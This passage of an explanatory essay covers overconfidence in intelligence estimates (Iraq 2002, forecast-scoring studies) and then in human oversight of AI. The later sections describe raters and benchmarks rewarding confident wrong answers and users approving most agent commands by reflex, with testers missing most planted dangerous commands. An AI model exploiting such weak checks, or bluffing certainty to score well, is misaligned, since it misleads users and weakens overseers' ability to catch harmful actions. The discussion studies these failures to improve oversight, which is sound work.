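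The council skipped its usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman doubted that a review would have helped and said the experts would have been an "amen chorus". An interagency committee of nuclear specialists also did not meet to discuss the tubes, despite several attempts, before the estimate was coordinated.

However, the agencies had formed most of their main beliefs before the deadline was set. The CIA had taken its position on the tubes 17 months earlier. In December 2000 the agencies had already judged that Iraq kept stocks of chemical and biological agents. To save time, the drafters copied much of the text from existing papers.

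The committee's chapter *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* reports that many analysts said more time would not have changed their basic conclusions. The earlier papers support this claim, although the analysts had a reason to defend judgements they had already published. The committee agreed that haste had not caused the fundamental errors.

Haste may have affected the wording more. Two CIA analysts said the summary should have used "we assess" or "we judge" to introduce the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The WMD Commission traced the loss of such phrases to an attempt to make the classified estimate agree with a public paper that the council had started separately in May. A State Department analyst said that with more time, the summary could have better reflected the body of the estimate.

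In the experiments on hurried doctors, confidence tended to fall or stay the same under time pressure. The wording of the 2002 estimate could become more confident without anyone feeling surer, because the drafters lost some of the doubts while editing.

The agencies had also become more certain in ways that haste doesn't explain. In December 2001 they saw only "possible preparation" for renewed uranium enrichment, but by October 2002 most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had also gone from thinking that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying that it had them, largely because of Curveball.

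### Political pressure and the reward for agreement

Both inquiries looked for evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions, and neither found any. All the analysts who spoke to the WMD Commission denied that this had happened. The CIA's ombudsman, who investigates complaints of political interference, reached the same view after confidential interviews. However, he thought no analysts in the agency's history had worked under more pressure to produce so much for such senior officials.

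These findings are good evidence against direct orders but weaker evidence against subtler influence, because people can't always tell what has shaped their judgement. The Commission's mandate also did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence.

Paul Pillar, the senior intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the pressure had worked indirectly. Analysts knew the administration was heading for war and which conclusions it would welcome. Officials kept asking for material that supported their case, which affected how analysts spent their time. Pillar thought analysts would naturally favor the conclusions the administration wanted, perhaps without noticing. He expected the effect to appear mainly in caveats and word choice, where no single change would look like interference.

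The Commission recorded a similar account from the holder of Pillar's post, whom it did not name. He described a "zeitgeist" of official interest in Iraq's weapons but said it had not dictated the conclusions, and he did not see how analysts could have reached different ones. Together, these accounts suggest that pressure could have raised analysts' confidence even if it did not change their conclusions.

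The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate suggests political influence but does not prove it. The agencies already believed that Iraq still had chemical and biological agents before the Bush administration took office in January 2001, so that belief can't have come from the administration. Foreign intelligence services also thought Iraq had such weapons. Their agreement is limited evidence of independent judgement, because the services had shared much of their information, sometimes without identifying the source.

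The evidence of pressure from within is better. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre told the Commission that managers rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. However, in a 2004 survey, the centre's analysts were less likely than the CIA's analytical branch as a whole to say that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones (17% compared with 23%).

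After the invasion, one of the centre's analysts concluded that Curveball had lied. The analyst said that his office director accused him of "making waves" and that he was later asked to leave. Another analyst who pressed for a correction on chemical weapons also had to leave. Both cases came too late to influence the 2002 estimate, but they show what could happen to people who questioned it.

Analysts also had a less selfish reason to lean towards the worst case. They knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, and that troops could die if they weren't warned. It made sense to prepare them for chemical weapons even if it was far from certain that Iraq had any. But the estimate's readers did not learn that analysts had leaned this way, so they could mistake a precaution for a conclusion based on evidence. Doctors face the same temptation to assume the worst when they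 treat a patient for pneumonia just in case.

### Dismissals after disputed assessments in 2025

In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang Tren de Aragua and was not directing its operations in the United States. President Donald Trump had claimed the opposite in March, when he invoked a 1798 wartime law to deport alleged members. FBI analysts partly disagreed with the council because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

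The New York Times reported on emails in which Joe Kent, then acting chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, asked for the document to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or Trump. The council kept its main finding. In May, after the assessment became public, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working to end the politicisation of intelligence.

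In June the Defense Intelligence Agency made a preliminary assessment that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence in him but gave no detailed public explanation.

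The disagreements, Kent's emails and the dismissals are documented. That the officials lost their jobs because of the assessments is an inference from the order of events, and Gabbard's office gave a different reason. The effect on other analysts is also unclear. If they saw the dismissals as punishment, they would have learned to avoid unwelcome conclusions, which is different from being rewarded for sounding certain. Some might then agree with the president more firmly than the evidence allowed, while others might hedge everything. Expressing doubt offered little protection in the Iran case, where officials had described the disputed assessment as low-confidence.

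### Jervis's objection

The political scientist Robert Jervis had earlier studied for the CIA why it failed to foresee Iran's revolution. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that the official inquiries had been too quick to assume that a wrong answer must come from bad reasoning. He thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain about Iraq but might well have led them to the same conclusion.

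There was a strong case that Iraq still had banned weapons. It had made and used chemical weapons and lied about its programmes. It obstructed inspectors even though this prolonged damaging sanctions, and the simplest explanation was that it still had something to hide. In fact, Saddam had destroyed his stocks but wanted to look strong at home and abroad, so he left other countries unsure whether he still had weapons. An analyst who suggested this in 2002 would have had little evidence. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons and halt nuclear work, and the WMD Commission conceded that even a spy with access to one of them would have left doubts. The commission also thought that closer study of Iraqi politics would probably not have changed the agencies' conclusions.

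If Jervis is right, the agencies' avoidable mistake was misjudging how well their evidence supported their conclusion. They could reasonably have thought that Iraq probably had chemical weapons, but they should have recognised that this belief rested mostly on Iraq's past behaviour and that their recent evidence was thin. Suppose the evidence justified 70% confidence and the agencies conveyed 90%. Since the weapons did not exist, the Brier score for that judgement would be 0.81 at 90% and 0.49 at 70%. An estimate of 70% would still have favoured the wrong conclusion, but it would not have been overconfident.

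The inquiries partly agreed with him. The Senate committee accepted that analysts could reasonably conclude that Iraq might have kept some chemical and biological weapons, but not that it certainly had them. The WMD Commission said the agencies should have been "less wrong" and, more importantly, more candid about what they did not know.

The objection is weaker for the nuclear judgement. Comparing the tubes with a rocket that Iraq had declared six years earlier did not require knowing what Saddam was thinking. Better analysis would probably have changed the CIA's conclusion about the tubes, and the agency itself said that without that conclusion it would not have judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

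It is much harder to say whether a more cautious estimate would have prevented the war. Pillar thought the administration had decided to invade for other reasons and used the intelligence mainly to justify the invasion.

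## Intelligence judgements scored against outcomes

The Iraq estimate was only one document. To find out whether intelligence analysts are usually overconfident, researchers have compared large numbers of judgements with outcomes. Two large studies had opposite results: in one, Canadian analysts' reports were accurate and, if anything, too cautious, while in the other, a survey, security officials from NATO countries and their partners were badly overconfident.

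### Canadian forecasts that were accurate and cautious

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts that 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. In internal versions of their reports, they attached numbers to their forecasts, such as 1 out of 10 for "very unlikely" and 9 out of 10 for "almost certain", but the finished reports contained only the words. Two outside experts later established what had happened and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

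The researchers could not score every judgement, as the table shows.

| Judgements in the reports | Number left |
|---|---|
| All judgements | 3,881 |
| Forecasts, without explanations of events or "if" statements | 2,315 |
| Forecasts precise enough to have a number | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts by a single analyst, with complete data | 1,514 |

The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of these forecasts, and their average confidence was roughly 86%. Their average Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better). Giving the overall frequency of the events as every forecast would have scored 0.240. Mandel and Barnes removed most of the miscalibration by treating a stated 75% as 90% and a stated 90% as certainty, though they tested this correction on the same forecasts used to derive it.

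The result depends partly on which forecasts the study omits. It leaves out those worded with terms such as "could" and "might", to which analysts gave no number, and 381 numbered forecasts whose outcomes were too mixed or unclear to call. The Brier score rose to 0.090 with partial credit for the unclear outcomes, and was 0.097 with "could" and "might" read as 50%, but both scores are still very good.

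The study is stronger evidence that the analysts weren't overconfident than that they were underconfident. Suppose they were as confident about the 381 unclear forecasts as about the others. Their underconfidence would then disappear if only about 56% of the unclear ones counted as right, which is possible when events partly supported a forecast and partly contradicted it.

The analysts don't seem to have done well mainly because their forecasts were easy. Some may have been easy, since predicting little change is often right, and one published example is a forecast that neither of two countries was likely to launch a war within six months. But the analysts were more underconfident on forecasts that experts rated as harder (typically by 11 points, compared with 4 on easier ones), whereas people usually become more overconfident as questions get harder. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic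 Intelligence* (2018), a follow-up by Mandel and Barnes, scored 2,013 forecasts. It found underconfidence again and no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

These analysts received no systematic feedback on their accuracy, so they are evidence against the claim that people without such feedback become overconfident. But they did learn some outcomes. An analyst who follows a country for a living will hear whether its president lost an election, even if nobody records how often the analyst's forecasts are right.

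### Survey answers from NATO countries and their partners

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officials at four military colleges. The officials came from more than forty countries, and almost three quarters were serving military personnel. The civilians included diplomats and intelligence staff. Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

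| Stated chance that a statement was true | Share of those statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of participants scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. They knew something about the subjects, since statements they thought more likely were more often true, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit to their scores. Friedman calculated that 96% of participants would have scored better by making every answer less certain. Among officials who answered in words, statements called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

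The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they read. Friedman asked some of them to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. An analyst who asks only whether Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges may make the same mistake. Friedman recommends weighing the rival explanations side by side.

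The officials gave quick answers, mostly about facts, and nothing important depended on them. They were not supposed to look anything up, and nobody reviewed their answers. Only 2,546 of the judgements were forecasts. The officials were even more overconfident on these, though the questions may have been harder. A survey can also make people look overconfident if its author favours questions with surprising answers. The results therefore measure officials' first impressions rather than the quality of finished intelligence.

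The survey is also limited as evidence about working conditions, because 775 people recruited online were about as overconfident as one group of officials who took the same survey. If security work made people overconfident, we would expect the officials to be more overconfident than the public. Their careers seem to have left an ordinary human tendency uncorrected. A lack of feedback could explain this, since every group told Friedman that feedback of this kind was new to them.

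### Old nuclear estimates and vague reports

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, re-examined US estimates from 1957 to 1966 of which countries wanted nuclear weapons. He excluded 54 judgements that used words such as "could" or "possibly", leaving 199 that he could test. Close to 80% of these were correct, but accuracy changed sharply over the decade. The figures below come from the paper's online appendix.

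| Stated probability | Proved true, 1957–58 | Proved true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% of 17 | 76% of 33 |
| 95% | 80% of 5 | 82% of 11 |
| 100% | 43% of 14 | 94% of 31 |

Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. In his appendix, he makes a good case against some other explanations. New spy satellites mostly photographed countries other than the ones where estimates improved. Vague judgements did not become more common, so analysts weren't simply wording their doubtful forecasts more vaguely.

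But the timing doesn't fit the learning explanation well either. The estimates normally covered the next ten years, so the forecasts from 1957 ran to 1967, but most of the improvement had happened by 1960. By then, analysts could only have noticed that countries such as Sweden and West Germany weren't yet behaving as predicted. The estimates were also repeatedly about the same countries, so one mistaken belief could produce several wrong judgements.

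Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, studied 41 more recent US reports, each giving the shared view of analysts from several agencies. The reports expressed probability in words, so five experienced analysts who had not written them estimated the numerical probabilities the reports implied for a total of 99 events.

When the readers inferred a probability of around 70% from the reports, the event happened 33% of the time. At around 90%, it happened 60% of the time, and at around 30%, only 3% of the time. In the 30% cases, the reports expressed too little certainty that the events wouldn't happen, so they seem to have exaggerated the chance of something happening rather than expressed too much certainty in general.

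Readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people answered, their estimates differed by 50 points or more. Policymakers who read the same reports may have disagreed just as widely about how confident the analysts were.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the five readers had made their own forecasts before interpreting the reports. The probabilities they inferred from the reports correlated strongly with their own views. The reports also looked more accurate when good forecasters interpreted them. Some of the poor calibration may therefore come from the readers.

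### Volunteers who saw their scores

The Good Judgment Project was a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made for the project over three years. The volunteers answered questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. The sponsor avoided questions with obvious answers. Forecasters had to state probabilities, saw their Brier scores and appeared on a leaderboard.

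On average they were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. The gap was wider when they claimed complete certainty, because they were then right only 84% of the time.

This fits the idea that feedback and rewards for accuracy prevent overconfidence. But all the volunteers received scores, so we can't tell from the project how they would have done without them. Being able to skip questions and update their forecasts as news came in may also have helped. People in their second or third year were about as well calibrated as people in their first, so any improvement from the scores probably came early.

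### Why analysts might hedge

The Canadian and NATO results can both be right, because the tasks were different. Officials in the survey gave first impressions, while the Canadian analysts were specialists who usually consulted other experts and then had to satisfy a manager. Friedman suggests that most officials may be intuitively overconfident, and that their organisations may correct this and sometimes overcorrect it. Review doesn't always correct overconfidence, as the Iraq estimate showed.

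Analysts also have some choice about what to predict. Managers and policymakers influence the topic, but an analyst can make a clear forecast where she has good evidence and write "might" where she doesn't, much as a firearms examiner can answer "inconclusive". Officials in the survey had to give a probability for every statement, although they could say 50%.

Mandel and Barnes suspect that the Canadian analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and policymakers. The political experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied for a 2005 book, who knew their forecasts would remain anonymous, were overconfident. The Canadian analysts were also more underconfident about matters that were more important to policymakers (typically by 7 points, compared with 4 on less important ones). They were no better at telling which of the important events would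 happen, so the difference seems to come from greater caution rather than skill.

In 2011 Tetlock and Barbara Mellers described a pattern they called accountability ping-pong. Critics blame an agency for ignoring the signs when it misses a threat, and for seeing signs that weren't there when it raises a false alarm. The agency then guards against the kind of error it was last blamed for.

Incentives can lower an analyst's stated confidence as well as raise it. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance of an attack. She may say 90% if she expects blame for missing an attack, or 50% if she expects blame for a false alarm. If she doesn't know which mistake her critics will punish, she can protect herself with a vague phrase that fits either outcome.

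In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they must justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know, but tend to move towards the audience's views when they know them. This could also help explain why US analysts, who knew the administration's position, became more certain about Iraq while the Canadian analysts remained cautious.

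Accountability can't be the whole explanation. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts a quiz about city populations. The quiz was anonymous, so the analysts weren't accountable to anyone for their answers. Kelly and Mandel expected them to be overconfident, and they were when they had to give a range that they were 90% sure contained the right number. On true-or-false questions, however, they were underconfident.

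Question difficulty may explain part of the difference from the NATO survey. In an earlier test, people got about 69% of Kelly and Mandel's true-or-false questions right. Friedman's statements seem to have been harder, which leaves more room for overconfidence.

### What training changes and whether it lasts

Friedman randomly assigned 689 officials to read a warning before the survey. The warning, which took two minutes to read on average, showed how overconfident earlier groups had been and explained that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. The officials who read it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not. About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. Even with the warning, the average official scored worse than they would have by always answering 50%.

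Kelly and Mandel's analysts took a much longer course of three to four hours. They practised on quiz questions, received feedback and learned ways to check their confidence. In one, they imagined a prize and chose between winning it if the right answer fell within their range and winning it on a spin with a 90% chance of success. Anyone who prefers the spin is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it.

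After the course, the analysts gave better-calibrated ranges but became even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Analysts who improved on one task did not tend to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made the analysts less confident, rather than better at judging their own accuracy. The study had no untrained comparison group. In some of the medical experiments, feedback likewise seemed to change doctors' overall confidence without teaching them which diagnoses to doubt.

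General caution helps only people who are already overconfident. When officials think something is likely, Friedman advises them to treat its chance as closer to 60% than 90%. The table below applies that advice to statements from his survey and to a hypothetical analyst who is right 98% of the time when she says 90%.

| | Brier score at 90% | Brier score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Survey statements, 57% true | 0.354 | 0.246 |
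| Invented analyst's forecasts, 98% true | 0.026 | 0.164 |

The advice helps the officials but makes the analyst's score about six times worse. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, warn that intelligence training focuses on overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence. They worry that this will mainly make analysts hedge more, which would make their reports less useful to policymakers.

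It is unclear how long the benefits last. Friedman surveyed each group only once, and half of Kelly and Mandel's analysts took the second quiz within about a day of finishing the course. Moore and colleagues note that the gains faded in two older studies that involved many hours of training.

The Good Judgment Project has the best evidence of a lasting effect. It randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training beforehand.

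| | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

The training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, lowering confidence by about 1.5 points and raising accuracy by slightly less than one point. The benefit lasted through the following forecasting year, but the volunteers kept making forecasts and seeing their scores throughout that year. An analyst who takes the same course and then returns to an office that keeps no scores might lose the benefit sooner.

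*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy and so don't know which way their analysts err. According to MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, some analysts oppose scoring because they believe that if an event doesn't happen, that can't show whether a forecast of it was accurate. This is true of a single forecast, but the outcomes of hundreds of forecasts can show how accurate they were overall.

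Warnings are harder to score fairly. If a government acts on a warning and prevents an attack, the warning will count as a false alarm, and an analyst who wants a good score might hesitate to give the next warning.

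## People who rate, approve and review the work of AI

Intelligence analysts rarely see their judgements scored, and the same is probably true of many people who check the work of AI systems. Some compare two answers from a language model and pick the better one. Others decide whether an AI agent may run a command on their computer, and others review code that a model wrote before it goes into a product. They can all be wrong without knowing it, but they differ in how soon a mistake is likely to be found, how much time they have and what they gain by checking carefully.

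### Raters who can't check the facts

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then usually train it further on people's preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes it, raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

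A typical reward model gives each answer a score *r*. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Suppose raters who can't tell which of two answers is right choose the more confident one 60% of the time. The reward model will fit their choices by scoring confident answers about 0.4 points higher. If developers trained the language model only to maximise this score, it would sound confident every time, not just 60% of the time. In practice, developers usually limit how far this training can change the model, but a mild preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the model.

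Raters who know the facts can counter this by marking down confident mistakes. But a rater with a few minutes to compare two answers about a rare drug interaction may be able to judge only which one reads better. *The Polite Liar* argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data, and suggests fact-checking and expert raters as remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters who are tired or don't care may assume that longer answers are better.

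Raters are also unlikely to learn about their mistakes. Someone who later acts on a false answer can't report the error to the rater who preferred it. If a company judges raters by how often they agree with each other, raters who all prefer confident answers will look reliable.

Reward models are meant to predict raters' choices, so they offer indirect evidence of what raters prefer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested a preference for vagueness or jargon. The penalty for expressing uncertainty may therefore come partly from the reward models rather than the raters.

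### How users respond to a confident answer

Studies of ordinary users show more directly how people respond to confident wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked three models from 2024 to answer multiple-choice questions in five languages and say how certain they were. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Two smaller Llama models got 39% and 49% of their strongly worded answers wrong, and these answers were no more accurate than their hedged ones.

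The researchers then showed bilingual speakers hard trivia questions with the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They relied heavily on strongly worded answers in every language. They paid some attention to hedges, but less in Japanese, where hedging is more common, than in English. People rely even more on plain statements than on emphatic ones such as "I'm certain".

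Other studies suggest that people don't always favour confidence. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several styles of AI help for judging information. Users did not prefer the "Oracle" style to more contemplative ones, although it improved their accuracy most. The style they liked best did not reliably improve their accuracy. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one way of displaying uncertainty raised users' confidence in the AI's answers from 3.24 to 3.52 on a five-point scale and lowered confidence in their own answers from 4.28 to 4.09. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found a case where people trusted confident judgements too little.

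*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" in a model's answer made users more likely to check it. This helps when the facts are easy to look up, but otherwise the user still has to decide how far to trust the model.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn which AI adviser to trust. They varied both the adviser's accuracy and the feedback. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers chose questions that were hard to judge, and an earlier group choosing between two options had got only 47% right. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how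 often it persuaded people on the fifth question.

| Model's record on the first four questions | Persuaded people who got feedback | Persuaded people who got none |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Participants tended to trust the model from the beginning and lost that trust only when they saw it make mistakes. Those who learned the correct answer after each discussion came to distrust the model that had misled them. Without feedback, the always-wrong model was at least as persuasive as the always-right one.

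These results are strong evidence that people need feedback to judge an AI adviser's reliability, at least when they can't work out the answers themselves. But the experiments lasted only five discussions, and the researchers had told the model to argue for false answers, which it presumably did more persistently than a mistaken model would. Participants were also taking advice, whereas a rater who compares two answers can see where the answers differ.

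### Tests that reward a guess

Developers also judge models by standard tests, which can reward unjustified confidence even when no rater is involved. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. By contrast, the Houston crime laboratory could count "inconclusive" as a satisfactory answer from its firearms examiners.

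A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If each one costs *L* points, a model with probability *p* of being right should answer only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

With no penalty, it should always guess. With a penalty of three points, it should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that only one of ten influential tests gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. They also tried a simple way to reduce false answers. A model answered each question twice, then submitted its first answer if it judged the two consistent and declined to answer if it didn't. The percentages below follow from the scores they published for 4,326 factual questions.

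| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% and 61% | 28% and 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% and 42% | 44% and 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% and 36% | 47% and 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% and 34% | 30% and 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's score on a test that counts only right answers. A developer who wants to top the rankings therefore has a reason not to use it.

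Models declined more often when the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, but still not often enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The models themselves were overconfident, and people who rely on their answers may become overconfident too.

### A 97% approval rate

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files and running commands. For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked users to approve such actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

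Users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suggests that many people approve commands by reflex. It published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people check badly.

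The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers catch harmful requests. If 30 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect checker approves 97% of them all, and so, on average, does someone who refuses 3% at random. But the random checker would refuse only about one of the 30 harmful requests.

| | Perfect checker | Random refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30 of 30 | About 1 of 30 |
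| Safe requests refused | 0 of 970 | About 29 of 970 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The comparison with plans is also inconclusive. A user can reject a safe plan because it isn't what she wanted, and she is the best judge of that. Whether a command is dangerous is often a harder technical question.

A company can measure how well people check by planting harmful requests among ordinary ones, much as the Houston laboratory hid test cases in its examiners' work. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

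Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, but unless the researchers randomized the timing, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked through fastest.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Both would make people look more careless than they are in ordinary work. Even so, a detection rate of 13.6% is hard to reconcile with the idea that people approve nearly everything because they have checked it and found it safe.

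A human check on top of the automated one would have added little. Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check allowed, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked, so the commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. As with the FBI's fingerprint examiners, a second check adds little when it misses the same errors as the first.

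A full assessment would also count how often people refuse safe commands, since someone who refuses everything catches every dangerous one. The time people spend on each request would help show whether they read it. To find out whether they misjudge their own reliability, researchers would have to ask them how many dangerous commands they expect to catch, because a tester who knew she was barely reading the requests would be careless but not overconfident. Anthropic reports no such estimates.

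Some users clearly know that they aren't checking, so they are hardly overestimating how carefully they check, though they may underestimate the risk. A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start in a mode that skips all permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command.

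### Automation bias and rare errors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists several obstacles to overseeing AI agents. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another is that people agree with an AI system more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. A third is that people lose practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle only the situations it can't, while taking away the routine work that would keep them skilled enough to do so.

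Impatience, as well as trust in the machine, might lead someone to approve a bad command. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's user has two jobs, getting a task done and supervising the agent that does it. Each approval request interrupts the first job. Approving it immediately lets the work continue, while a careful check usually leads to the same approval a minute later. Showing users the agent's mistakes might correct excessive trust, but it wouldn't make them less impatient.

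People also tend to miss errors more often when errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool, a task resembling baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They got used to finding nothing and gave up searching sooner.

Rarity also makes each warning sign less convincing. Suppose that an odd file path is 20 times as common in harmful commands as in safe ones. If one command in ten is harmful, a command with an odd path has a 69% chance of being harmful. If only one in 1,000 is, the chance is

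0.001 × 20 / (0.001 × 20 + 0.999) = 2%

If running a harmful command is 100 times as bad as refusing a safe one, a user should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above about 1%. A user who refuses only commands that are probably harmful will therefore approve some that she should refuse. When errors are rare, she has to be cautious about commands that are almost certainly fine, which is hard to keep up for hours.

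People who approve an AI agent's commands can become overconfident because harmful commands are rare. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, someone who approves every request without checking it has an 82% chance of getting through 200 requests without a harmful one. She may then conclude that she is good at judging commands. As agents improve, harmful commands should become rarer and this misleading feedback more common. A filter that shows people only the suspicious requests could help by making harmful ones a larger share of what they see.

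### Code review after output doubled

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code. A colleague can comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it before someone merges it into the product. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can revert (undo) it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that it should use AI to double its output, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within a year.

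| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

AI probably did not cause all of the increase in output. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months and estimated that adopting and using AI raised output by about half, though developers had chosen when to adopt it.

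The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. We might expect this when a target rewards merging changes but not finding faults in them.

He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers seem to have been spread more thinly across all the code, rather than trusting AI-written code more. An approval without comment doesn't prove carelessness, because the reviewer may have read the change and found nothing wrong.

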